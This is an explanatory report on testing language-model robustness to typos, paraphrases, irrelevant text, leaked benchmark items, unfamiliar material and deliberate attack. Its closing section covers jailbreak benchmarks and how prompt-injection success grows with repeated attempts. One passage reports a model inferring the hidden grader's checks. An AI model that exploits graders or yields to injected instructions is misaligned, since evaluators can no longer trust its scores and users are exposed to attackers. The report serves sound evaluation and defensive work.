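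The results behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. The 95% interval for typing and spacing errors runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The intervals overlap so much that the table is weak evidence that Claude is more robust to these errors.

In tests of Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions, pairs of changes did more damage than single ones, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. One change rarely offset the harm of another, and the order of the changes affected the result. Testing each change alone will therefore tend to underestimate the loss of accuracy on messages with several faults.

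The results were more extreme on tasks without answer options. On HumanEval, where models write short computer programs, the score of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.6% to 1.8% when the testers corrupted the words of the task. The models had copied the corrupted words into their code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so programs with sound logic no longer ran. A programmer would notice this failure at once, but it may not be realistic, because people who paste code into a prompt rarely split its variable names.

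Wording accounted for about half of the variation in correctness for most of the open models, and for more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because each variant ran only once. They are not fixed properties of the models, since a harsher set of perturbations would raise them, but they are useful for comparing models under the same fifteen changes.

The share also differed by benchmark, exceeding half on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models already answer correctly, so wording accounts for most of the remaining variation. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, since even GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, scored only 63.8% without reasoning when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a subset of GPQA. Guessing may explain the GPQA result better, because a model that guesses on a hard question can easily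 switch to a different option when the wording changes.

Asking Claude to reason step by step made it only slightly more robust to typos, missing small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without written reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning reduced the loss by about 15%, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The changes also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to a language model that graded it. This may be why reasoning helped so little.

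GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many testers use to save computing time. Its results may be worse than a user would see with more reasoning, but in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, typos hurt the later GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning on than off. The only safe course is to test with the setting that the service will use.

### Fluent changes compared with typing errors

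Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, reached a different conclusion about typing errors. They devised 17 kinds of change, including swapping two letters, making sentences passive, and rewriting text in a casual style or in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. For each kind, they made about 100 changed items per task. The six tasks included working out who a pronoun refers to, judging whether a review is positive, following instructions and solving school maths problems. The score is the share of items whose result flips in either direction. The large models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

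Overall, natural changes such as a different sentence structure or style did more harm than corrupted letters, and negation was especially damaging. Larger models were more robust only to surface changes, and on some tasks the reasoning models were less robust than the others. The effect of each change also depended strongly on the task, so a developer cannot test a model on sentiment and assume that the result applies to names or pronouns.

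Otmakhova and colleagues' results conflict with those of *Brittlebench* partly because their changes were smaller. They kept each change as small as possible and discarded texts that had changed more than expected, so their spelling test is much milder than putting a typo in every second word. Some of their changes also alter the right answer. For example, "They were afraid of the robots" becomes "They were not afraid of the robots", and human annotators give the new sentence a new label where it needs one. A model that keeps its old answer when the label changes has failed to respond to a change in meaning, which is a serious fault but the opposite of changing its answer after a harmless rewording. A score that combines the two faults cannot distinguish between them.

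A change from a wrong answer to a right one also counts against a model. When the researchers replaced names with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, the models' recognition of names improved more often than it worsened. A company that extracts customers' names from letters would still want to know this, because its error rate would depend on where the customers come from.

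### Do paraphrases change which model looks best?

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of paraphrases alone, in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then tested 34 models, all but one open, from very small ones to Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B. The models had to reply with the number of an option, and the researchers took each model's most probable reply, which removes the randomness of sampling.

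Across the six wordings, a model gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions on average, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. The researchers compared each model's score on the original questions with its scores on 1,000 random mixes of wordings. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the originals than on the mixes, 5 did about equally well and one did worse.

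This is good evidence of the effect's direction but weaker evidence of its size. With some 14,000 questions, the random mixes differ very little, so a fall of a few tenths of a point can put a model among the 28. The average accuracy of the 34 models was about 59% on the original wording and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. These averages may not cover exactly the same questions, but they suggest a loss of four or five points.

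In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, paraphrases lowered the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points, Claude's by 0.4 and GPT-5's by 5.7. Its researchers suggest that language models' paraphrases may be easier to understand than the originals because their style is more uniform. That cannot explain the difference, since Lunardi and colleagues also used a language model to paraphrase. The answer format might explain some of it, because the models in *Brittlebench* could write out their reasoning before answering, while the 34 models had to answer at once. However, when Lunardi and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning with a vote over five attempts, accuracy usually rose by less than 3% and answers became about 7% less consistent. The studies share only two benchmarks and very few models, so the cause remains unclear.

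Lunardi and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed much the same, while in *Brittlebench* a single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. These findings differ mostly because the two studies use different definitions of a changed ranking.

Lunardi and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares all possible pairs of models:

tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

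Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, and the study of 34 models reports values above 0.9 on every benchmark. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so tau can still be 0.9 after about 28 pairs have swapped order. *Brittlebench* counts a single swap as a changed ranking. Six models form only 15 pairs, so one swap lowers tau to 13/15, or 0.87, and any change in the ranking puts tau below 0.9. The same behaviour can therefore easily be reported as a "stable" ranking in one study and a "changed" one in the other.

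The 63% is also easy to misread, because it counts a swap between any two of the six models. The paper on *perturber* describes it as a reversal between two models, which would be a much stronger claim. A perturbation is less likely to swap the two particular models a buyer is comparing than to swap some pair among the six.

The type of change accounts for part of the remaining difference. The 63% covers all the perturbations in *Brittlebench*, including the padding, which hurt some models badly and barely affected others. The testers also calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings before and after each change, where 1 again means an identical order. Without worked examples, these averaged 0.63 for added blank lines and 0.67 for quotation marks, but 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. Among six models, swapping two pairs of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.89, so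 even paraphrases changed the rankings slightly.

The closeness of the models' scores probably matters less. Among the six open models, three of the 15 pairs are within about 3 points of each other on clean text. Among the 34 models, roughly one pair in eight is that close, and scores range from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%. Pairs that are far apart hardly ever swap places, so a wide range of models makes a ranking look stable. Lunardi and colleagues also rank the models by the median over many random mixes, in which some questions keep their original wording. This reduces the effect of any single paraphrase.

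A high tau across 34 models is little help to a company choosing between two models that score one point apart. The company should test both on variants of its own questions and look at the items on which they differ.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Users often send more text than the question needs. To isolate the effect of this extra text, Zhang and colleagues put about 21,000 characters of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; the Diamond subset of GPQA; Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off or, if that wasn't possible, at its lowest setting.

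Average accuracy changed by no more than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but results on individual questions were much less stable. The table shows instability and worst-tail loss, the measures from the previous section, after subtracting the noise floor. The worst tail is the worst-hit tenth of the questions.

| Model and benchmark | Average change (points) | Instability (%) | Worst-tail loss (points) |
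|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, GPQA | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 shows the effect most clearly. Its average on MMLU-Pro did not change, yet it lost almost 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions and gained about as much elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6%, but its average also rose by 8.5 points, so comparing averages would have revealed a change.

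The largest worst-tail loss, 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3, concerns only 19 of the 190 questions in the GPQA sample. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the loss was 61.7 points (95% interval 40 to 75) on answers that the researchers had not used to pick the worst-hit questions. The interval is wide, but even a 40-point loss would be unacceptable to anyone asking one of those 19 questions.

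The results suggest that testers can't collect the fragile questions once and use them to check every new model, because these questions mostly differ between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in any two models averaged 0.00. Each model's worst tenth contained 50 of the 500 questions, and two models typically shared about 8 of these, compared with 5 expected by chance. Measurement noise cannot explain the lack of a pattern, because the changes within each model were repeatable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

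The characteristics of the questions also did little to predict which answers would change. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers changed somewhat more often when a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the extra text would help or hurt. For GPT-5.4, adding ten tokens of invented words affected almost entirely different questions from adding ten thousand (a correlation of 0.08), so a developer who finds the questions that fail with a short preamble learns very little about which ones will fail with a long one.

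Invented words are artificial, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random tokens, and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark. All three caused instability, and the earlier questions and answers caused the most. They are also the most realistic condition, because people often ask a chat assistant several unrelated things in one conversation. The questions affected by the different kinds of text partly overlapped, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

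Reasoning protected more here than it did against typing errors in Claude. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and worst-tail loss fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, worst-tail loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6 points. GPT-5.4 improved sharply when it went from no reasoning to a low setting, but a high setting did not reduce worst-tail loss any more than a medium one.

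The kind of error probably explains the difference. Most of GPT-5.4's new mistakes on MMLU-Pro were calculation errors, which working through the problem in writing helps to avoid. This helps less when a model fails to recall a fact, as in SimpleQA, or misreads a mistyped question. Even at the high setting, GPT-5.4 sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

These figures can go out of date with a single release. Without reasoning, the worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro was 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 for GPT-5.5. But a newer version is not always more stable. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, were less stable after the final training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although both scored higher on clean questions.

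### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Every result so far depends on a program or model that marks replies as right or wrong. Suppose the correct option is "B: photosynthesis" and the model writes "Plants do this by photosynthesis." A script that looks for the letter B records an error. If a different prompt makes the same model write "B", the script records a success, and the model appears to be sensitive to wording although it gave the right answer both times.

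Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They wrote twelve prompt templates that differed in the instructions and the answer format, such as letters or numbers for the options. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with these templates and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities a model gave the options in multiple-choice questions, and extracted the answer by rule for most other questions. The other method used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to decide whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

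On ARC's harder questions, the conventional score of the open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the automated grader. Rankings also became more stable. For the same four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, a second science benchmark, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. On MATH, where the conventional method could recognise equivalent formulas, the correlation was 0.96 with both methods, so a carefully written script can do as well as a language model.

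The experiment is strong evidence against careless scoring but weaker evidence that the models themselves are robust, and some of its data suggest they are not. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions, and only 52% on GPQA, received the same mark under every template. The annotators judged the replies to the remaining questions right under some templates and wrong under others. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random sampling cannot explain these differences.

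The objection also applies mainly to changes in the instructions. If a tester adds typing errors to a question and leaves the instructions alone, a rigid script should misread the replies about equally often with and without the errors. The errors distort the comparison only if they also make the model stop following the required format. A disturbance probably had this effect in *Brittlebench*, whose script accepts an answer only if the model puts it between two specified markers. With worked examples and five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, although guessing would have given it over 20%. A model is unlikely to score so far below chance unless many of its replies contain no answer that the script can read. Without worked examples, the model scored 21.9% with the quotation marks, which is close to guessing. The largest drop in the table for *Brittlebench*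 comes from this test and should not be read simply as lost knowledge.

The losses measured for the stronger models are more reliable. When the testers compared Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning, they left out every question for which they could not extract an answer. Claude still lost 2.79 points without reasoning.

The best test of the objection is the work on irrelevant text, because Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade all the replies. If rigid matching were the main cause of the instability, the instability should have largely disappeared, but it did not. The grader certainly makes mistakes too, but those that vary at random from one reply to the next also occur in the undisturbed runs, so they are included in the noise floor that the researchers subtract.

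Other results deserve more caution because they do not show what the models would have written if they had been free to answer in full. In a preview of tests with *perturber*, replacing words with ones that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there", hardly changed average accuracy on ARC but changed about fifty of each model's answers. The preview compared the probabilities of the options, as the conventional method of Hua and colleagues did, and the 34-model study relied on the most probable next token. Both kept the answer format the same, which makes a large distortion less likely.

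A tester can easily check how much of a particular model's measured drop comes from the script misreading its replies. The tester first stores the complete replies and counts the unreadable ones separately for the original and the disturbed text. If disturbance raises the number of unreadable replies from 2 to 40 in a thousand, up to 3.8 percentage points of the drop may be due to format. The tester then rereads the replies whose result changed, or a random sample of them, and corrects any results the script got wrong.

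Whether a reply that a program cannot read should count as a failure depends on who or what receives it. A customer who reads "Plants do this by photosynthesis" has the right answer. But the insurer's routing software accepts only "urgent" or "routine", so a paragraph about a burst pipe is a failure for that system.

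## Testing on unfamiliar material

Suppose the insurer starts to cover boats. Customers now write about moorings, bilge pumps and masts, and testers can't produce such messages by respelling old ones about kitchens and cars. To find out how well the model handles them, testers need messages unlike any in its training data.

It is hard to know which material is unfamiliar to a model, because most developers don't publish their training data. A tester cannot look up whether the data included ten thousand messages about boats or none. OLMo models are among the few exceptions. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting leaked test questions, includes one among its test cases because the training text is public and searchable.

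A common shortcut is to use material from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its main training text ends. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains why the model may still have seen such material. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025, and the physics olympiad took place that July. But Google released the model in February 2026, and developers can add newer material in the last rounds of training. Only a test that appeared after the model's release is certain to be new to it.

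### When the test is already in the training data

A model that has read the test questions with their answers can repeat the answers from memory, which inflates its score. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and identified inflated scores of this kind as one of three major problems.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked questions in four base models, the raw versions before assistant training. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a typo from the original, "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options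 and the reference answer all matched. The table gives the average score over all 20 of their benchmarks and the results for three of them, including GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | GSM8K leaked (%) | OpenBookQA leaked (%) | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
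| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when every leaked item is marked wrong. This correction is harsh, because the model could have solved some of those items anyway. Its score on GSM8K falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items were not detected as leaks. ERNIE therefore answered about 86% of these remaining items correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the remaining items were clean, the six-point difference would be a modest estimate of what memory added. However, Qin and colleagues warn that a model can have seen an item without reproducing it in their test, so some of the remaining items may also have leaked.

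Leaks can make a model look either fragile or robust. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems in both an ordinary test and a new one without the help of leaks. If the ordinary test leaked and raised that score to 90%, the tester sees a 20-point drop and attributes it to the unfamiliar material. If both tests leaked, the model scores 90% on each and appears perfectly robust. A small drop is therefore evidence of robustness only if the new test had not leaked.

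Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on test material. They mixed web text with up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores rose close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, like those of models that had never seen the test. Random sampling also disrupted the recall of memorised solutions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about two.

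Rewording and renumbering therefore expose pure memorisation very well. But these models were far too small to solve the problems without memorising them. A large model that has memorised a question may also be able to work out the answer, in which case rewording the question barely lowers its score.

Testers who can see a model's probabilities can also check for memorisation. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured how often showing a model examples from the same benchmark lowered the probability it gave a text, a sign that it may have memorised the text. Among four small models, this happened for between 21% (Gemma-2-2B) and 78% (Falcon3-3B-Instruct) of GSM8K items. It happened for none of the items in a version with redefined arithmetic operators, which the paper claims only memorisation of the original problems can explain. That claim is too strong, because the examples also show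 what the new operators mean, which should raise the model's probabilities whether or not it had memorised the originals.

### Building a fair comparison

Testing a model on unfamiliar material takes more preparation than testing it on text with typing errors, because the tester has no original version of each item for comparison.

1. Name what changes: the subject, the language or dialect, the date, or the structure of the problem. Kumar and Mishra separate unfamiliar knowledge, style and language. A message about a boat in Welsh combines at least two of these, so a failure on it would not reveal the cause.
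2. Have people write or collect new items without help from a language model, and keep the items unpublished.
3. Match the difficulty of the ordinary items as closely as possible, for example in length, number of steps and size of numbers. *Excess Separability* suggests checking this with a simple classifier that sees only such surface features and guesses which set an item belongs to. If it is right about half the time, the sets match on those features.
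4. Add a control, such as people who answer both sets, or an old model that cannot have seen either.
5. Compare the model's loss with the loss that its ordinary accuracy predicts.

The control can change the conclusion considerably. Suppose the insurer's model correctly labels 90% of ordinary messages and 78% of messages about boats, a loss of 12 points. If experienced claims handlers fall from 95% to 90% on the same messages, the boat messages are probably harder for anyone, which leaves only about 7 of the 12 points for unfamiliarity to explain. This estimate is rough because what is hard for a person may be easy for a model.

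### Effective robustness

Models that do well on ordinary material usually do well on unfamiliar material too. A good score on the boat messages may therefore reflect nothing more than a strong model. Effective robustness is a measure that takes this into account:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy predicted from the ordinary set

If the prediction is 70% and the model scores 74%, its effective robustness is +4 points.

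The prediction comes from other models. The tester runs a group of reference models on both sets, plots their accuracy on the shifted set against their accuracy on the ordinary one, and fits a line through the points. Suppose that four reference models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on ordinary messages, and 40%, 52%, 64% and 76% on messages about boats. The line is then

predicted accuracy = 1.2 × ordinary accuracy − 32

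A new model that scores 85% on ordinary messages should score 70% on messages about boats. If it scores 74%, it has done better than expected, although it still lost 11 points. Results from real models scatter around the line, so four models would be far too few to fit it reliably. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) covers more than 350 models.

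The choice of reference models matters a great deal. In that study, the line came from models fully trained on data from the same source as the ordinary test. A general model without that training scores lower on the ordinary test, which lowers its predicted score on unfamiliar material, so it can look robust simply because it lacked the training. Because companies today don't disclose their training data, outsiders can't tell which models have had it.

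Leaked test items can reverse the result. If they raise the new model's score on the ordinary set from 85% to 90%, its predicted score on the shifted set rises to 76%, and the same 74% is now 2 points below the prediction. If items from the shifted set leak, the model looks more robust than it is.

The line is also unreliable outside the range of the reference models. For a model with 20% ordinary accuracy, the formula above predicts an impossible accuracy of −8%. Researchers often reduce this problem by fitting the line on a scale that stretches the values near 0% and 100%, but this rescaling doesn't help much if no reference model is as strong as the one under test.

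Even with a perfect line, a score of 74% on 500 items has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so +4 is barely distinguishable from zero. A positive value is also only relative to the reference models. If they all handle boat claims badly, a model can beat the prediction and still be useless for those claims.

### Fresh and altered school mathematics

GSM8K contains about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. OpenAI published it in 2021, so later models may well have trained on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned human writers to produce a new equivalent, GSM1k. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 remained after quality checks and after matching the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

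The researchers also tested whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy. Models with larger losses tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which points to partial memorisation. The strongest models of the time lost almost no accuracy. Even Phi-2, with a drop of 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so although memorisation had inflated its GSM8K score, the model could also solve problems it had not memorised.

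*Excess Separability* objects that such a gap could also come from imperfect matching or from GSM1k being harder in some way. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty. But a harder test should have lowered the scores of all models of similar strength by about the same amount, and it did not. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt the exact size of the drops than their existence.

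In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, made 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

In a separate test, the researchers added a clause to maths problems that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total, although they should have been counted. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. The researchers concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason logically.

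Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment, without the added clauses, on 20 of the open models. When they treated the 50 versions of each problem as related rather than independent, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8 models. With Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic.

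This undermines the sweeping conclusion about reasoning, but it does not show that the other 12 models were robust. With only 100 original problems, a real loss of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Most models lost accuracy, but that does not settle whether they were robust, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their altered versions, every model's accuracy would tend to drop.

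None of the models in the repetition was recent or had more than 30 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) provides some evidence on later ones. It applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when irrelevant context was added. School mathematics is no longer a demanding test, since the best models already exceeded 95% on GSM8K in mid-2024. GSM1k can no longer be assumed to be new to models, because its makers promised to publish it by June 2025.

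Current models still do worse when harder tasks are altered. Qin and colleagues ran two coding models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They suspect that the models were overfitted to the familiar tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. A new requirement, such as lowercase file names, gives a model one more thing to get wrong, so it would probably lower the score even if the model had never seen the original task.

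Another benchmark provides more specific evidence about Kimi. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no mention of vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it named all four ranges that the hidden grading script checks. During normal work, it mentioned possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automated grader counted these cases, so a few may be wrong.

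### New users, languages and years

Real users change in ways that no test writer plans for. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a public collection of a million requests sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They grouped the English requests by date, by place, and by how early and how often a user had appeared. They then trained 81 models, all based on Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B or Llama 3 8B, on requests from one group and tested them on requests from another. In each of 192 settings, GPT-4o judged whether the model's reply was better than that of a model trained on the same group that the test requests came from.

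The models trained on the wrong group lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were different kinds of user. These percentages measure how often the models lost, not how far their accuracy fell. A model can lose most comparisons with replies that are only slightly worse, and two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. The disadvantage was clear but much smaller than average in one example, where a model trained on the first months lost 53% of the comparisons on requests from four months later, tied 15% and won about 30%.

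The results for user groups are the most convincing. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions. If one group had better training examples, its model would win in both directions and the average would stay near half. For dates, the opponent always had the newer data, so part of its advantage could come from better replies by newer OpenAI models. The study provides little evidence about the largest commercial models, because Seegmiller and Preum deliberately fine-tuned small models on narrow groups, but it is directly relevant to a company that trains a small model on its own customers' messages.

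According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models tolerate mild shifts but can fail abruptly when they meet a different language or highly specialised jargon. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested models on medical questions in multiple languages. DeepSeek-R1 scored around 91% in most of them, but 66% and 72% in two. A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, scored about 70% in most languages, but only 10% and 11% in the same two. An average over all the languages would hide both failures, so a clinic should look only at the scores for the languages its patients speak.

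When a model does worse on problems published after its training data end, it is hard to tell whether the problems are unfamiliar or harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a reasoning model, whose training data end in July 2024, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems but only 36.7% of the new ones, and all its finished answers on the new ones were correct. The paper therefore attributes the drop to unfinished reasoning on harder or less familiar problems, rather than to the model having memorised old answers.

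This doesn't rule out memory as a cause, because a model may finish an old problem more easily if it has seen the solution. The 2025 competition also has only 30 problems, and 11 right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 54%. To separate the effect of age from that of difficulty, the tester would need to use human competitors' results on each problem to compare old and new problems of the same difficulty.

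### Tasks with unfamiliar rules

Another approach is to invent tasks that depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, did this with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

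The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the 62.7% result. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that passes the state of the environment to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, and the 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task. Neither score is wrong, but only the 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness.

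The 37-point difference is larger than most of the losses from unfamiliar material described above. A tester who runs the ordinary set with one harness and the new set with another could therefore mistake the effect of the harness for a lack of robustness, or miss a real loss. The tester should use the same harness for both sets and report it with the model's version, its reasoning setting and the number of attempts. As with the reasoning setting, a company should test with the harness it will use in practice, even if the resulting score cannot go into a public ranking.

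## Testing against deliberate attack

Adversarial inputs are deliberate, unlike the accidental disturbances described so far. Claims handlers read messages labelled "urgent" first, so any customer who wants faster service has a motive to attack the insurer's model. If one customer finds a phrase that makes the model label a message about a scratched door handle "urgent" and posts it on a forum, thousands of others can copy it.

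A model that labels 95% of honest messages correctly may still fail every time somebody uses a particular phrase. The tester therefore needs to measure the worst performance an attacker can cause within stated limits, rather than the model's average performance.

### The opponent's limits

If a test sets no limits on the opponent, the opponent will always succeed, because they could rewrite the insurer's software to produce any label they want. The tester therefore has to decide at least what the opponent can see and change, how many attempts they get, and what counts as success.

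*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain a reply that the system would normally refuse. It limits the attacker's access to sending one message and reading the reply. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or the hidden instructions from the company that runs it. These limits describe a stranger using a public chat service quite well, but not someone who has downloaded an open model and can inspect or retrain it.

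Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any reply that is not an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and some require a reply that fulfils the harmful purpose. Suppose that 100 attempts produce 30 replies that are not explicit refusals, of which 18 make a real attempt to answer and 6 fulfil the harmful purpose. The success rate is 30%, 18% or 6%, depending on the definition.

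Maple and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that approves of a crime but gives no practical help counts as a successful attack in their benchmark, though not under the strictest definition. For an agent that handles payments, the tester must also decide whether an attack succeeds when the agent abandons its task or only when the attacker receives the money.

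The usual measure is

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

Testers also use "attack success rate" to mean the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all of them in the same 8 scenarios. The attack success rate is 2% when counted by attempt and 8% when counted by scenario.

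### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model that resists 99 attacks out of 100 will therefore probably fail against someone who tries 100 times. To keep the chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 2,000. This chance is the pass@k measure from earlier, which is suitable here because an attacker needs only one success.

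Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success rate (%) | Predicted if independent (%) |
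|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99 |

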